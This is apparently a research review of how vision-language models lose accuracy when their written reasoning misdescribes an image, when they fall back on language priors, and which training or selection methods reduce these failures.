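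The same change can lower accuracy when the discarded cue is useful. In the earlier drawings of two shapes, the front shape was always larger. On the 431 drawings with a visible overlap, reasoning lowered five of seven models' scores by 8.4 to 25.8 points. When answering directly, these models may have relied on size, so a correct direct answer doesn't prove that the model saw the overlap. The paper's title, *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, therefore slightly overstates how well direct answers show that a model saw the image correctly.

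To find where the chains went wrong, Zhang checked which answer the model favoured after each sentence. In chains that turned a correct direct answer into a wrong one, the correct option still had an average probability of 0.73 two to three sentences before the change. The probability then fell below one half at a particular sentence and stayed below it. That sentence stated a spatial relation in 69–89% of these cases, depending on the model.

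Two AI judges compared a sample of these sentences with the drawings of overlapping shapes. Of the sentences they could assess, 88.0% contradicted the image, compared with 9.4% of similar sentences from chains that ended in a correct answer. In a small check, the judges agreed with Zhang's labels on 23 of 24 sentences.

Many of the false relations agreed with what the question suggested. In one example, the question was about a hexagon, and the two drawings differed only in whether the hexagon was in front of the other shape. Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly for both drawings when asked directly. When it reasoned first, it wrote both times that the hexagon was on top and answered yes.

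The models seem to have the correct information when they write these sentences. In three of the models, a probe recovered the true depth order with 88–93% accuracy from the hidden state at the word for the relation. Zhang trained and tested the probe within groups of sentences that made the same claim, so it couldn't get the answer from the word itself.

This is further evidence against forgetting, at least at the first written relation, where the probe was applied. But when Zhang pushed the hidden states in the direction the probe had found, overall accuracy didn't improve. The information is in the model, but we don't know whether the model can use it in that form when generating text.

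### Where 3,014 answers went wrong

Across three sets of drawings, seven models answered correctly when answering directly but incorrectly after reasoning in 3,014 cases. Two AI judges classified each case by the last relation the model wrote before its conclusion. The shares are in percent.

| Model | Cases | False relation | True relation, wrong answer | No relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 470 | 66 | 7 | 27 |
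| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 365 | 64 | 22 | 15 |
| InternVL3-8B | 449 | 52 | 23 | 25 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 539 | 38 | 28 | 34 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 541 | 23 | 61 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 473 | 96 | 2 | 2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 177 | 83 | 6 | 11 |
| All | 3,014 | 57 | 24 | 20 |

Bad transcription thus accounts for more than half of the losses, and for nearly all of them in Qwen3-VL-8B. The most common mistake, misreading which shape covered the other, accounts for 38% of all losses.

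In another 24%, the model described the scene correctly and then drew the wrong conclusion. This happened mostly when the question reversed the relation. For example, a model might write "F is in front of K" and then answer no to "Is K behind F?" After writing a true relation, models got 29.5% of these reversed questions wrong, compared with 2.4% of questions that kept the relation's wording. Molmo-7B-D lost most of its answers this way. The image would help little with these errors, since the model has already described it correctly.

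Reasoning also turned 2,502 wrong answers into right ones, and 75% of these ended in a true relation. Across the 19,817 questions the seven models answered in total, reasoning changed 15.2% of the answers from right to wrong and 12.6% from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore fell by only 2.6 points, even though more than a quarter of the answers changed between right and wrong.

### Changing one sentence

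If the answer follows the text, correcting the text should correct the answer. Zhang took the first sentence in which a model said which shape was in front and replaced it with either the true relation or a neutral sentence. The model then continued from there. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Direct | Own reasoning | Neutral sentence | True relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 69.4 | 54.4 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
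| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 95.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 77.6 | 67.0 | 65.0 | 97.0 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 65.1 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 100.0 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 91.2 | 76.1 | 74.9 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.1 | 68.5 | 70.4 | 98.4 |

When the researcher wrote a true first relation for the models, five of the six scored 14.3 to 34.9 points higher than when they answered directly. This wouldn't work in practice, because the researcher has to know the answer to write the sentence. But it shows that these models can reason correctly from a true statement, and that their failure is in writing one. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 99.2% after a true first relation and only 17.6% after a false one.

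Removing the claim didn't help, because the models went on to make new errors at about the same rate. Correcting it helped the other models but not Molmo-7B-D, which had trouble with the wording of the correction. After reading that F was in front of K, it answered only 17.1% of the reversed questions correctly.

The correction also has to come early enough to affect what follows. When Zhang changed the first relation but left the rest of the chain as it was, the models got at most 16.5% of the previously lost questions right, because the later sentences still led them to the wrong answer.

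### When writing helps

These results imply that writing a description helps when the relation the model writes is more accurate than its direct answer, as long as the model doesn't lose that advantage when drawing its conclusion.

Let $W$ be the share of questions on which the written relation is true, and $D$ the accuracy of direct answering on the same questions. Let $t$ be how often the answer agrees with a true relation, and $f$ how often it agrees with a false one. With only two options, an answer that disagrees with a false relation is correct. The accuracy after reasoning is therefore

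$$C = tW + (1 - f)(1 - W),$$

and the change from direct answering is

$$C - D = (W - D) - (1 - t)W + (1 - f)(1 - W).$$

The first term is the gain or loss from writing the relation. The second subtracts cases where the written relation is true but the answer is wrong, and the third adds cases where the relation is false but the answer is right.

On the drawings with balanced height and size, Molmo-7B-D wrote a true relation 93.0% of the time, while its direct answers were correct 88.1% of the time. If its answers had always followed the relation it wrote, its accuracy would have risen by about 5 points. But when the written relation was true, the answer agreed with it only 79.2% of the time, which lowered accuracy by 19.3 points. Answers that departed from false relations recovered only 2.0 points, so accuracy fell by about 12 points overall.

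The table below leaves out errors in drawing conclusions, to show how well $W - D$ by itself predicts the result. The last column covers all questions, including those where the model wrote no relation.

| Model | Questions | $W$ | $D$ | $W - D$ | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-7B-D | Balanced drawings | 93.0 | 88.1 | +5.0 | −13.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | Balanced drawings | 76.9 | 64.5 | +12.4 | +4.8 |
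| Qwen3-VL-8B | Drawings with larger front shape | 61.5 | 83.0 | −21.5 | −20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Depth, CV-Bench | 93.0 | 95.1 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Depth, CV-Bench | 53.8 | 76.4 | −22.6 | −23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Depth, BLINK | 72.6 | 82.3 | −9.7 | −11.3 |

CV-Bench and BLINK are public benchmarks that include questions about which of two things is closer to the camera. Across 13 combinations of model and benchmark, $W - D$ predicted the change with an average error of 1.3 points, compared with 6.5 points for predicting no change. The written relation was less accurate than the direct answer in 11 of the 13, so reasoning usually lowered accuracy on these questions.

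This accuracy is unsurprising, because the formula is true by definition and $W - D$ must be close to the actual change if answers nearly always follow the text. Calculating $W$ also requires the model's written reasoning and the correct answers, and by then the model's accuracy can be measured directly. The rule is therefore more useful for finding out why reasoning helped or hurt than for deciding in advance whether to use it.

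Writing a description first does help some models. MiMo-VL-7B-RL and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, two models trained to reason, gained 5.7 and 8.2 points on the balanced drawings because the relations they wrote were correct more often than their direct answers. When they wrote a false relation, their answers still followed it at least 94% of the time. Qwen3-VL-32B did worse despite being larger, falling from 96.3% to 90.3% on the same drawings.

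On a mixed set of 767 questions about natural photographs, reasoning changed the seven models' accuracy by −3.1 to +1.3 points, and no change was statistically significant. But accuracy fell on the BLINK questions about depth and spatial relations, and rose by 8.6 points on questions about which object was higher up. A benchmark that mixes such questions can hide the harm reasoning does on some of them.

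### A similar effect in people

Zhang compares the models' failure to verbal overshadowing, a human effect that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990 in *Verbal Overshadowing of Visual Memories*.

In both people and VLMs, a description can displace more accurate visual information. But people trying to recognise a face they have described have to rely on memory, while a VLM still has the image in its context when it answers. In that sense, text lock-in is the odder failure. The comparison is useful for describing the result, but it doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause.

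### Does forgetting still matter in long chains?

Zhang's results have a narrow scope. The questions are about spatial relations and have two possible answers, and many use drawn shapes. An error about a chart or a count may have a different effect, especially when the answer depends on several observations. Ordinary prompted reasoning chains are limited to 512 tokens, and most are much shorter. Zhang is also the sole author and provided the only human labels for checking the judges.

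The different conclusion in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* is more likely due to the tasks than to the length of the chains. A spatial question may need only one look at the image, but a mathematics problem can require a new detail halfway through, and a model that has stopped using the image will then make mistakes. Length doesn't fully explain the difference, since Vision-R1's chains averaged 291 tokens on six benchmarks and those of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking averaged 307 on the spatial questions, where filler of the same length did no harm.

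Forgetting could therefore still matter in long chains. Two papers on training methods, *Remember-R1* (2026) and *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026), treat it as a central problem there. Researchers would need to repeat the filler and image-swap tests on chains of several thousand tokens to distinguish forgetting from bad transcription.

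Without such tests, a drop in accuracy with length is ambiguous, because a longer description also contains more statements that could be false. Small reading errors add up, as they did for GPT-5 on the grid puzzles, so mistakes would be more common in longer chains even if the model used the image equally well throughout.

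## When do models answer from text patterns instead of the image?

A model can answer wrongly without misdescribing the image, because the wording of a question often suggests an answer by itself. Most people asked which bird sits on a pirate's shoulder would guess a parrot without looking. VLMs make the same kind of guess, and they sometimes give that answer even when the picture shows an eagle. Researchers call this a language prior.

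VLMs can answer a surprising number of benchmark questions without the image, but this doesn't show that they ignore the image when they have it. When a picture contradicts the answer that text patterns suggest, they usually follow the picture. They follow the text patterns more often when the picture is unclear or the patterns are strong, though these two conditions explain only a small part of the variation between cases.

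### What each test can show

| Test | What the researcher changes | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Blind test | Removes the image | Whether the text is enough for an answer |
| Moving information | Takes facts out of the text and leaves them in the image | Whether the model can get those facts from the image |
| Rewording | Changes the question but keeps the image | Whether the wording affects the answer |
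| Contradicting picture | Shows something unusual | Whether the model follows the picture or its expectation |

The blind test, which removes the image and asks the same question, is the easiest test to run, but it is also the easiest to over-interpret, because a model that gives the same answer with and without the image may still have used the image when it had one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares $M(I, q)$, the model's answer to question $q$ with image $I$, to $M(\emptyset, q)$, its answer without the image. The paper treats this comparison only as a proxy for whether the model used the image, because the output alone doesn't show what the model relied on.

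The two accuracies do set limits, however. If a model gets a share $A$ of the questions right with the image and $B$ without it, the share $s$ that it gets right only with the image satisfies

$$A - B \le s \le \min(A, 1 - B).$$

*HumanVQA* (2026) has 960 questions about pictures. GPT-6-Luna scored 88.4% with the images and 54.3% without them, so it got between 34.1% and 45.7% of the questions right only when it had the image.

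### A small gap in school mathematics

*MM-MATH* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of models with and without images, using a set of 5,929 middle-school math problems with diagrams. GPT-4o solved 31.8% of the problems with the diagrams and 27.6% without them, a loss of 4.2 points, and GPT-4V lost 2.7 points. Students averaged 80.4%. The problems had no answer options, so lucky guesses can't explain much of the models' scores without diagrams. The team concludes that the models relied mainly on the text.

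But the 4.2-point gap is only a lower limit. By the formula above, GPT-4o may have needed the diagram for up to 31.8% of the problems. The team also had GPT-4V find the first mistake in each wrong solution, and more than half of these mistakes were misreadings of the diagram. A model that misreads a diagram gains little from having it, so the small gap could come from misreading diagrams as well as from ignoring them.

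### Moving facts from the text to the diagram

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MATHVERSE*, varied how much of a problem the text gives away. They sorted the text of 2,612 mathematics problems into descriptions of what the diagram plainly shows, properties that take a closer look, such as two lines being parallel, and measurements, such as an angle of 45°. Annotators then made six versions of each problem. Accuracy on a sample of 788 problems, in percent, was:

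| Version | What the text contains besides the question | People | GPT-4V | Qwen-VL-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-dominant | Description, properties, measurements | 71.2 | 54.7 | 30.7 |
| Text-only (no diagram) | Description, properties, measurements | 41.7 | 48.7 | 28.9 |
| Text-lite | Properties, measurements | 70.9 | 41.4 | 26.1 |
| Vision-intensive | Measurements | 61.4 | 34.9 | 24.1 |
| Vision-dominant | Properties (measurements are in the diagram) | 68.3 | 34.4 | 24.1 |
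| Vision-only | Nothing (the question is in the picture too) | 66.7 | 31.6 | 21.4 |

GPT-4V lost 13.3 points when annotators removed the description and 6.0 when they removed the diagram, so it apparently relied more on the description than on the diagram. People lost almost nothing without the description. The 6.0-point loss is based on the paper's table, which lists GPT-4V at 48.7% without the diagram. The paper's text gives 41.1% instead, which would make the two losses about equal. But the same sentence ranks GPT-4V's score above the human score of 41.7%, so the table is probably right.

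People solved 41.7% of the text-only problems, which they could do without guessing because the text describes the figure. The diagram seems to have mattered more when that description was removed. On the text-lite problems, GPT-4V scored 41.4% with the diagram, while GPT-4, which received only the text, scored 20.7%. Comparing two different models is rough evidence, but it suggests that GPT-4V could use a diagram when the text didn't make it redundant.

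In MathVerse, some models scored higher without the diagram, by 5.1 points for Qwen-VL-Max and 5.6 for InternLM-XComposer2. But 70% of that score is for intermediate steps, which GPT-4V marked as right or wrong. On final answers alone, both models did worse without the diagram, by 1.8 and 5.8 points respectively.

### Different questions with and without pictures

*Evaluating Visual Mathematics in Multimodal LLMs* (Igualde-Sáez, Rhomrasi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on questions from the Kangaroo contest, a school mathematics competition in which many questions include a figure. The models received the questions in English, French, Spanish and Catalan, and were asked for an explanation before each answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly answered 45.4% of the questions with images and 75.9% of those without. GPT-4o scored 40.2% and 65.3%, and Llama 3.2 90B scored 15.0% and 16.5%.

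The two groups contain different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of vision alone. Questions with figures may be harder for other reasons, such as needing spatial reasoning that would be difficult in words too. Llama's small gap is also weak evidence that a model neglects diagrams, although the study interprets small gaps that way. The Llama models did worse than random guessing overall and often gave no answer, so their accuracy had little room to fall on questions with figures.

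Gemini's gap may arise because the model first turns the diagram into text and loses information in doing so. This is a conjecture, because the study scored answers and didn't examine what the models represented internally. A 2026 journal version by Igualde-Sáez and colleagues adds an error analysis that separates misidentified colours and shapes from trouble with geometric relations and three-dimensional figures. Both kinds of error could occur whether or not the model first describes the diagram internally in text.

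### Four new questions about the same picture

A better comparison keeps the images the same. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does this with 540 images from existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions about each image: one by making the original question harder, two by combining simpler questions about the image, and one after seeing only the image, so that its wording did not depend on the original question.

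All eleven models did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 64.6% on the original questions to 31.6%, and GPT-5 mini from 61.1% to 33.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written the questions, fell from 74.3% to 35.9%. The team also ran a blind test on six open models, with these results in percent:

| Model | Original, with image | Original, blind | Written from image, with image | Written from image, blind |
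|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Singla and colleagues present the benchmark as a measure of reliance on text, but models' scores without the image cast doubt on this. Qwen3.5-9B could answer only 8.7% of the original questions without the image, so losing all of those would explain at most 8.7 points of its 27.3-point fall. Most of the fall must have another cause, and the obvious one is difficulty. The new questions aren't paraphrases of the old ones, and Claude rated their difficulty 4.07 out of 5, compared with 2.50 for the originals. Human reviewers also had to correct 42.8% of the answers Gemini supplied with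 the new questions.

The blind scores may understate how much the text helps a model answer. A model without an image may say it can't see one instead of guessing, and the scoring counts that as wrong. Text can also help a model choose between two readings of an unclear image, which a blind test wouldn't detect.

One of the two remedies the study tests is adding the answers to related questions about the same picture to the prompt. When the added questions were of the kind Gemini had used to write the new question, accuracy rose by 8.0 to 18.5 points on average. These answers are correct facts about the image, so the result resembles the gain models get from true visual facts in StateLens and is weak evidence about priors.

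The other remedy is reinforcement learning. Singla and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 440 of the images, with 70% of the reward for a correct answer and 30% for the right format. Accuracy on the other 100 images rose by 17.1 to 26.7 points, depending on the type of question. On 200 questions from other sources, it rose from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. The gain on outside questions is more convincing, because they warn that part of the first gain may come from better formatting. But the reward doesn't require the model to use the image, so a higher score could come from better reasoning or reading as well as from weaker priors.

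A rewording test has to preserve the meaning of the question. *When Words Speak Louder than Images* (2026) gives ten examples in which the wording changes but the image and the correct answer stay the same. In one, a girl is smelling a mushroom that a woman is holding "up to her ___", and the model has to fill in the blank. It chose "nose", which had a probability of 0.998 based on the text alone. When the researchers changed the phrase to "in front of her ___", that probability fell to 0.148, and the model answered "face". "Nose" is arguably a fair completion of the first sentence, so this isn't a clear mistake, but the new wording changed the model's answer for the same image. The ten examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

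### Video questions that need no video

Blind accuracy is much higher on some video benchmarks. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch Before You Answer*, gave models only the questions and answer options from three of them. Accuracy in percent was:

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0 | 9.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47.0 | 38.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5 | 48.2 | 41.0 | 57.1 |
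| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3 | 52.7 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

The team summarises this as 40–60% of questions being answerable from text, but the figure includes lucky guesses. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $B = k + (1 - k)c$, so

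$$k = \frac{B - c}{1 - c}.$$

For GPT-5 on VideoMME, this gives $(48.2 - 25)/75$, or 31%. Across the seven models tested and the three benchmarks, $k$ ranges from 27% to 57%, which is still high for questions that are supposed to be about a video.

The researchers found four common ways models answer without the video. The wording can contain the answer, as when a question asks how a cookie changes after someone decorates it and one option is that it becomes more colourful. Common knowledge can be enough, for example, that a person climbing down a cliff probably relies on a rope. A model can rule out silly options, such as pouring cooking oil onto the floor instead of into the wok. It can also answer from a typical scene, such as a cat grooming itself, that happens to match the video.

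Accuracy without the video rose from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro on all three benchmarks, while the extra accuracy from seeing the video often stayed flat or shrank. A higher total score can therefore reflect better knowledge and reasoning, with no improvement in understanding the video.

### Is the benchmark at fault, or the model?

These benchmark scores show a flaw in the questions rather than in the models. A model that answers without the video that the climber relies on a rope has made a sensible inference, and a person would say the same. High blind accuracy therefore shows that a benchmark is a poor measure of vision, but not that a model would ignore a video in which the climber used a ladder.

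A model could learn to answer without looking if its training data also contains questions that can be answered from the text alone. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 30.9% of a popular training set of about 263,000 image and video questions without seeing the images or videos. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning on only the other 69.1%. With 64 frames per video, the trained model averaged 59.5% on the three benchmarks and 47.9% on the questions that need the video. Before this training, it scored 57.2% and 46.3%. Video-R1, an earlier model trained on the full set, scored 53.3% and 42.9%.

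The 6.2-point advantage over Video-R1 probably overstates the benefit of removing the questions. Another team trained Video-R1, using supervised training on written solutions before reinforcement learning. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with supervised training alone scored 55.1%, below the original model, so this stage could explain part of Video-R1's low score. Running the same reinforcement learning on the full question set would be a cleaner test.

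Models also sometimes answer as if they had an image when none was provided. In *MIRAGE* (2026), models that had received no image often described one that would justify the answer they chose. These descriptions were not noticeably different from the models' descriptions of real images. A fluent description at the start of a visual chain-of-thought therefore doesn't prove that the model used an image. In the same study, mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had learned the patterns of particular datasets.

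When a figure is missing, a model should usually say so instead of answering. *Seeing Is Solving*, a study of school mathematics, recommends that tutoring software treat such a refusal as a request for context and ask for the figure or a description of it.

### Pictures that contradict what the model expects

When the picture contradicts the answer that text patterns suggest, guessing from those patterns no longer helps, and the objection about bad questions is much weaker. The wording of a question can still reveal the answer, though. *Seeing is Believing* (2026) gives the example of a question about what is unusual about the colour of a rose. A model that can't see the picture may well pick black or white, because the question implies that the rose isn't red.

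If a model says that a three-legged peacock has two legs, it may have relied on what it knows about birds, or it may just be bad at counting legs. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by putting solved examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer 5. This in-context learning doesn't change the model's weights, so if it corrects the error, the model could already count the legs.

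The main test set has 650 ordinary pictures and 510 that contradict expectations. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy for Qwen3-VL-235B changed as follows, in points:

| Task | Contradicting pictures | Ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Counting legs | +29.4 | −6.3 |
| Colour of an animal | +18.9 | +2.3 |
| Shape of a traffic sign | +15.6 | +0.2 |
| Direction an object faces | +39.8 | +3.0 |
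| Position of one object relative to another | +12.3 | +2.9 |
| All | +27.2 | +2.9 |

If the examples had taught only the answer format, scores should have risen on both kinds of picture. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the same pattern, gaining 15.1 points on contradicting pictures and losing 1.6 on ordinary ones. The 4B and 8B models gained less, and their gains were less specific to contradicting pictures. Models of roughly 30 billion parameters from five families all improved on the two kinds combined, by 9.7 to 30.3 points.

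The examples may work by changing what the model expects, since a prompt full of animals with unusual numbers of legs makes a three-legged peacock less surprising. The drop in leg-counting accuracy on ordinary pictures fits this explanation. But the model still has to get the correct number from the picture, so it must have had the ability either way.

To find the source of the errors, the team used LatentLens to identify visual tokens that resembled words such as "peacock", then hid those tokens while the model answered. With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at counting legs from 40.9% to 58.8%. Hiding the same number of random tokens helped less on all five tasks. So recognising the animal contributed to the wrong count. A prior can take over even when the model uses the image, because the model can recognise a peacock in it and then answer from prior knowledge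 of peacocks.

Examples can't give a model an ability it lacks. When the pictures contained 8 to 16 simple shapes, with no animal to create an expectation, examples raised accuracy on some numbers and lowered it on others, such as 10 and 15.

### When fallback is likelier

The example of the pirate with the eagle comes from *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026), the most direct study of when models answer from text patterns instead of the image. Vankadaru and DuTell gave eleven open models a statement to complete and a picture that contradicted the expected completion. They counted a case only if the model gave the expected answer without a picture. With clear pictures, the models preferred the answer in the picture 64–82% of the time.

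The researchers then blurred the pictures or added noise, and modelled the probability $P$ that the picture's answer would win as

$$\log \frac{P}{1 - P} = a \log \tau - b\pi + c.$$

Here $\tau$ is the clarity of the picture, $\pi$ is the model's prior (how strongly it prefers the expected answer when it has no picture), and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fitted numbers. A positive $a$ means the model answers from the picture more often when the picture is clearer, and a positive $b$ means it does so less often when its prior is stronger. Both were clearly positive in ten of the eleven models. In the other, Gemma-3-12B, the effect of the prior was uncertain.

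For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $b$ was 0.22, so one more unit of prior strength multiplies the odds that the model follows the picture by $e^{-0.22}$, or about 0.8. That would turn a 73% chance into 69%. Blur had a larger effect. In the seven model fits where the researchers controlled the size of the image the model received, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the picture by 20 to 48 percentage points, whether the prior was weak or strong.

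The clarity of the object that contradicts the prior matters most. Turning the eagle grey could change the answer, but greying an equal area elsewhere had almost no effect. Shrinking the object to half its size also moved the four models tested towards the expected answer. A small or blurred detail is therefore especially risky if it's the only unusual thing in the picture. Sharpening the object in an already clear picture didn't help, and cropping the picture to the object usually made things worse.

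The effect of clarity also appeared in GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, so it isn't limited to older or smaller models. But clarity and prior strength together explained only 3–10% of the variation in the open models' choices, which is too little to predict whether a model will rely on its prior in a particular case.

Fallback also depends on the task and on how the model answers. In *VisioMath*, a benchmark of 1,800 school problems whose answer options are all diagrams, accuracy fell as the diagrams became more alike, and models often chose an option by its position instead of its content. Written reasoning can make fallback more likely. On the grey images in the spatial study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that it couldn't tell less often when it wrote out its reasoning.

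## How can a model be made to check its words against the image?

Some leading closed models go back to the image after writing about it, at least when it plainly contradicts their text. Open models rarely do, and asking them to look more carefully hasn't helped. Training works better, though a model may score higher after training without checking its text against the image.

### Models that look again

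Zhang ran the image-swap test on six closed models, using drawings of overlapping shapes. The swap reversed which shape was in front. Each model got back its own text, with the conclusion removed, as its earlier reply and had to answer with only the option letter. The table gives the image effect in points, where 100 means the answer always follows the image. The hard drawings had thin overlaps, low contrast, blur or extra shapes.

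| Model | Hard drawings, direct | Hard drawings, own text fixed | Easier drawings, own text fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 90.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini-4-Argon | 93.3 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62.0 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| HY4 | 18.0 | 4.1 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 14.0 | 2.7 | 12.8 |

The first three models followed the swapped drawing about as often as if they had written nothing, while the other three kept to their text. When Zhang also removed clauses that stated a conclusion mid-sentence, the effects for these three models on the easier drawings rose to 21–25 points, still far below the 76–99 points for their direct answers.

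This split coincides with a difference in settings. Zhang asked for the final letter at each model's lowest reasoning setting, which turned off hidden reasoning completely in Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and almost entirely in HY4. Claude Opus 5.5 still reasoned before every answer about a swapped drawing, and GPT-6-Astra did so for 145 of the 150 hard ones. Gemini-4-Argon doesn't report how much it reasons.

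Reasoning just before the answer may therefore be what makes a model check the image again. But the two groups of models also come from different developers and were trained differently, which could explain the result instead. Running one model with and without reasoning on the same fixed text would separate these explanations. The results from the few cases without reasoning are mixed. When GPT-6-Astra skipped reasoning for both versions of a drawing, it gave the same answer to both versions of all 5 hard drawings but followed the image for all 59 easier ones. Neither set of drawings is a fair sample, because the model chose when to skip reasoning.

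A model can also follow a swapped image without correcting its own misreadings. Claude's original description was false for 17 of the hard drawings. The image effect on these was −52.9 points, so Claude got at least 9 of the 17 original drawings wrong when asked again. When the swap made its description true, Claude often changed to the wrong answer. Zhang concludes that Claude detected the change in the picture rather than correcting a false description. Claude may instead have reread both drawings and misread them in the same way. In either case, most of its original errors remained after the second look.

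Text lock-in doesn't necessarily lower accuracy. On 576 questions about hard drawings, writing down the relations first changed the six models' accuracy by between −1.6 and +1.9 points, because the written relations were about as accurate as the models' direct answers. However, many of the direct answers also came after hidden reasoning.

### Remedies without training

Zhang tried several ways of helping open models without training them or giving them the right answer. None of them reliably beat direct answering.

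| Method | Change from direct answering, in points |
|---|---|
| Prompts to look at the image first | −2.1 and −4.4 on depth in photographs |
| A JSON record of boxes and which object is in front | −13.2 to +2.4 on drawings with a larger front shape |
| Taking the answer from the last written relation | +4.0 on balanced drawings, −5.4 on depth in photographs |
| Rejecting sentences that overturn the direct answer | −6.4 to +0.6 on three sets of drawings |
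| Choosing by how confident the direct answer is | −0.8 to +2.1 on held-out questions, none significant |

A stricter format, such as the JSON record, does not make a model check its words against the image. On drawings where size gave no clue to which shape was in front, models filled in the field for the front object correctly only 50–73% of the time, and they still tended to name whichever shape was lower.

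The more elaborate sentence filter measures the probability of the model's own direct answer after each sentence. If a sentence pushes this probability below one half, the model rewrites it up to four times, and the filter drops the sentence if every version does the same. In the six cases where reasoning had clearly lowered accuracy, the filter recovered 9.8 to 21.8 percentage points. But because it treats every departure from the direct answer as a mistake, it also undid 59 to 96% of the corrections that reasoning had made.

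### Training a model to answer from the image

Training reduced the lock-in more. In a pilot with Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang had the model write about newly drawn scenes, removed the conclusions from its texts, and trained it to give the right option letter for the image it was shown. There were 2,520 pairs of scenes, and the two scenes in each pair had opposite answers to a question about either overlap or left and right. One version of the training showed each text only with its own image, so the text contradicted the image only where the model had made a mistake, which was in 13.3% of examples. The other version showed each text with both images in the pair, so the text contradicted the image in half of the examples.

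| Measure | Untrained | Own images | Both images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image effect, pasted objects | 2.9 | 51.7 | 58.9 |
| Image effect, mirrored photographs | 1.3 | 90.7 | 93.4 |
| Direct accuracy, 4,015 questions on natural images | 81.3 | 84.4 | 84.2 |
| Direct accuracy, 767 held-out questions | 70.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| Change in accuracy from reasoning | −3.0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Answers that follow the text when a grey image replaces the mirrored photograph | 100.0 | 95.9 | 57.1 |

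To measure the image's effects, Zhang kept the untrained model's text fixed. With that text fixed, training on drawings alone made the model use photographs again, and a modest share of contradictions was enough. The version trained on own images still sensibly followed its text when the image provided no useful information. Training on both images taught the model, in part, to discount its text.

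After training, the model scored almost the same whether or not it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so writing no longer lowered its score but didn't raise it either. These results come from a single model on spatial questions. The training included the left-or-right question form used with the mirrored photographs, so the result on those photographs shows transfer from drawings to photographs but not to a new kind of question.

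### Comparing two answers

Parallax, a method that Wang and colleagues developed alongside StateLens, leaves the model as it is and chooses between two of its answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The model answers directly.
2. In a separate call, it writes a draft with visual evidence and calculations, followed by a second answer.
3. If the two answers agree, or if either has an unusable format, Parallax keeps the direct answer.
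4. Otherwise, a selector receives the image, the question and both answers. A note tells it which answer came with an unverified draft, but it doesn't see the draft.

The selector, a LoRA add-on to the same model, compares the direct answer with the reasoned one. For the chart with bars at 37 and 52, these might be 94 and 89. It compares them twice, once in each order, because models can favour an answer for its position. Parallax switches to the reasoned answer if the selector gives it an average probability of at least one half over the two orders. The team trained the selector on 4,433 ChartQA questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right.

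The results below are for Qwen3.5-9B on the 2,500 test questions in the original ChartQA. The last two columns count the wrong direct answers that each method corrected and the correct direct answers that it made wrong.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.68 | – | – |
| Step-by-step prompt | 78.64 | not reported | not reported |
| Built-in thinking mode | 75.12 | not reported | not reported |
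| Always the drafted answer | 71.40 | 131 | 513 |
| Parallax | 91.44 | 125 | 6 |
| Selector without training | 86.16 | 37 | 50 |
| Selector without the note | 90.48 | 100 | 5 |
| Selector with the full draft | 91.32 | 122 | 6 |
| Selector without the image | 90.28 | 127 | 37 |
| Selector with the wrong image | 89.84 | 127 | 48 |
| Selector with the note on the wrong answer | 87.32 | 16 | 0 |

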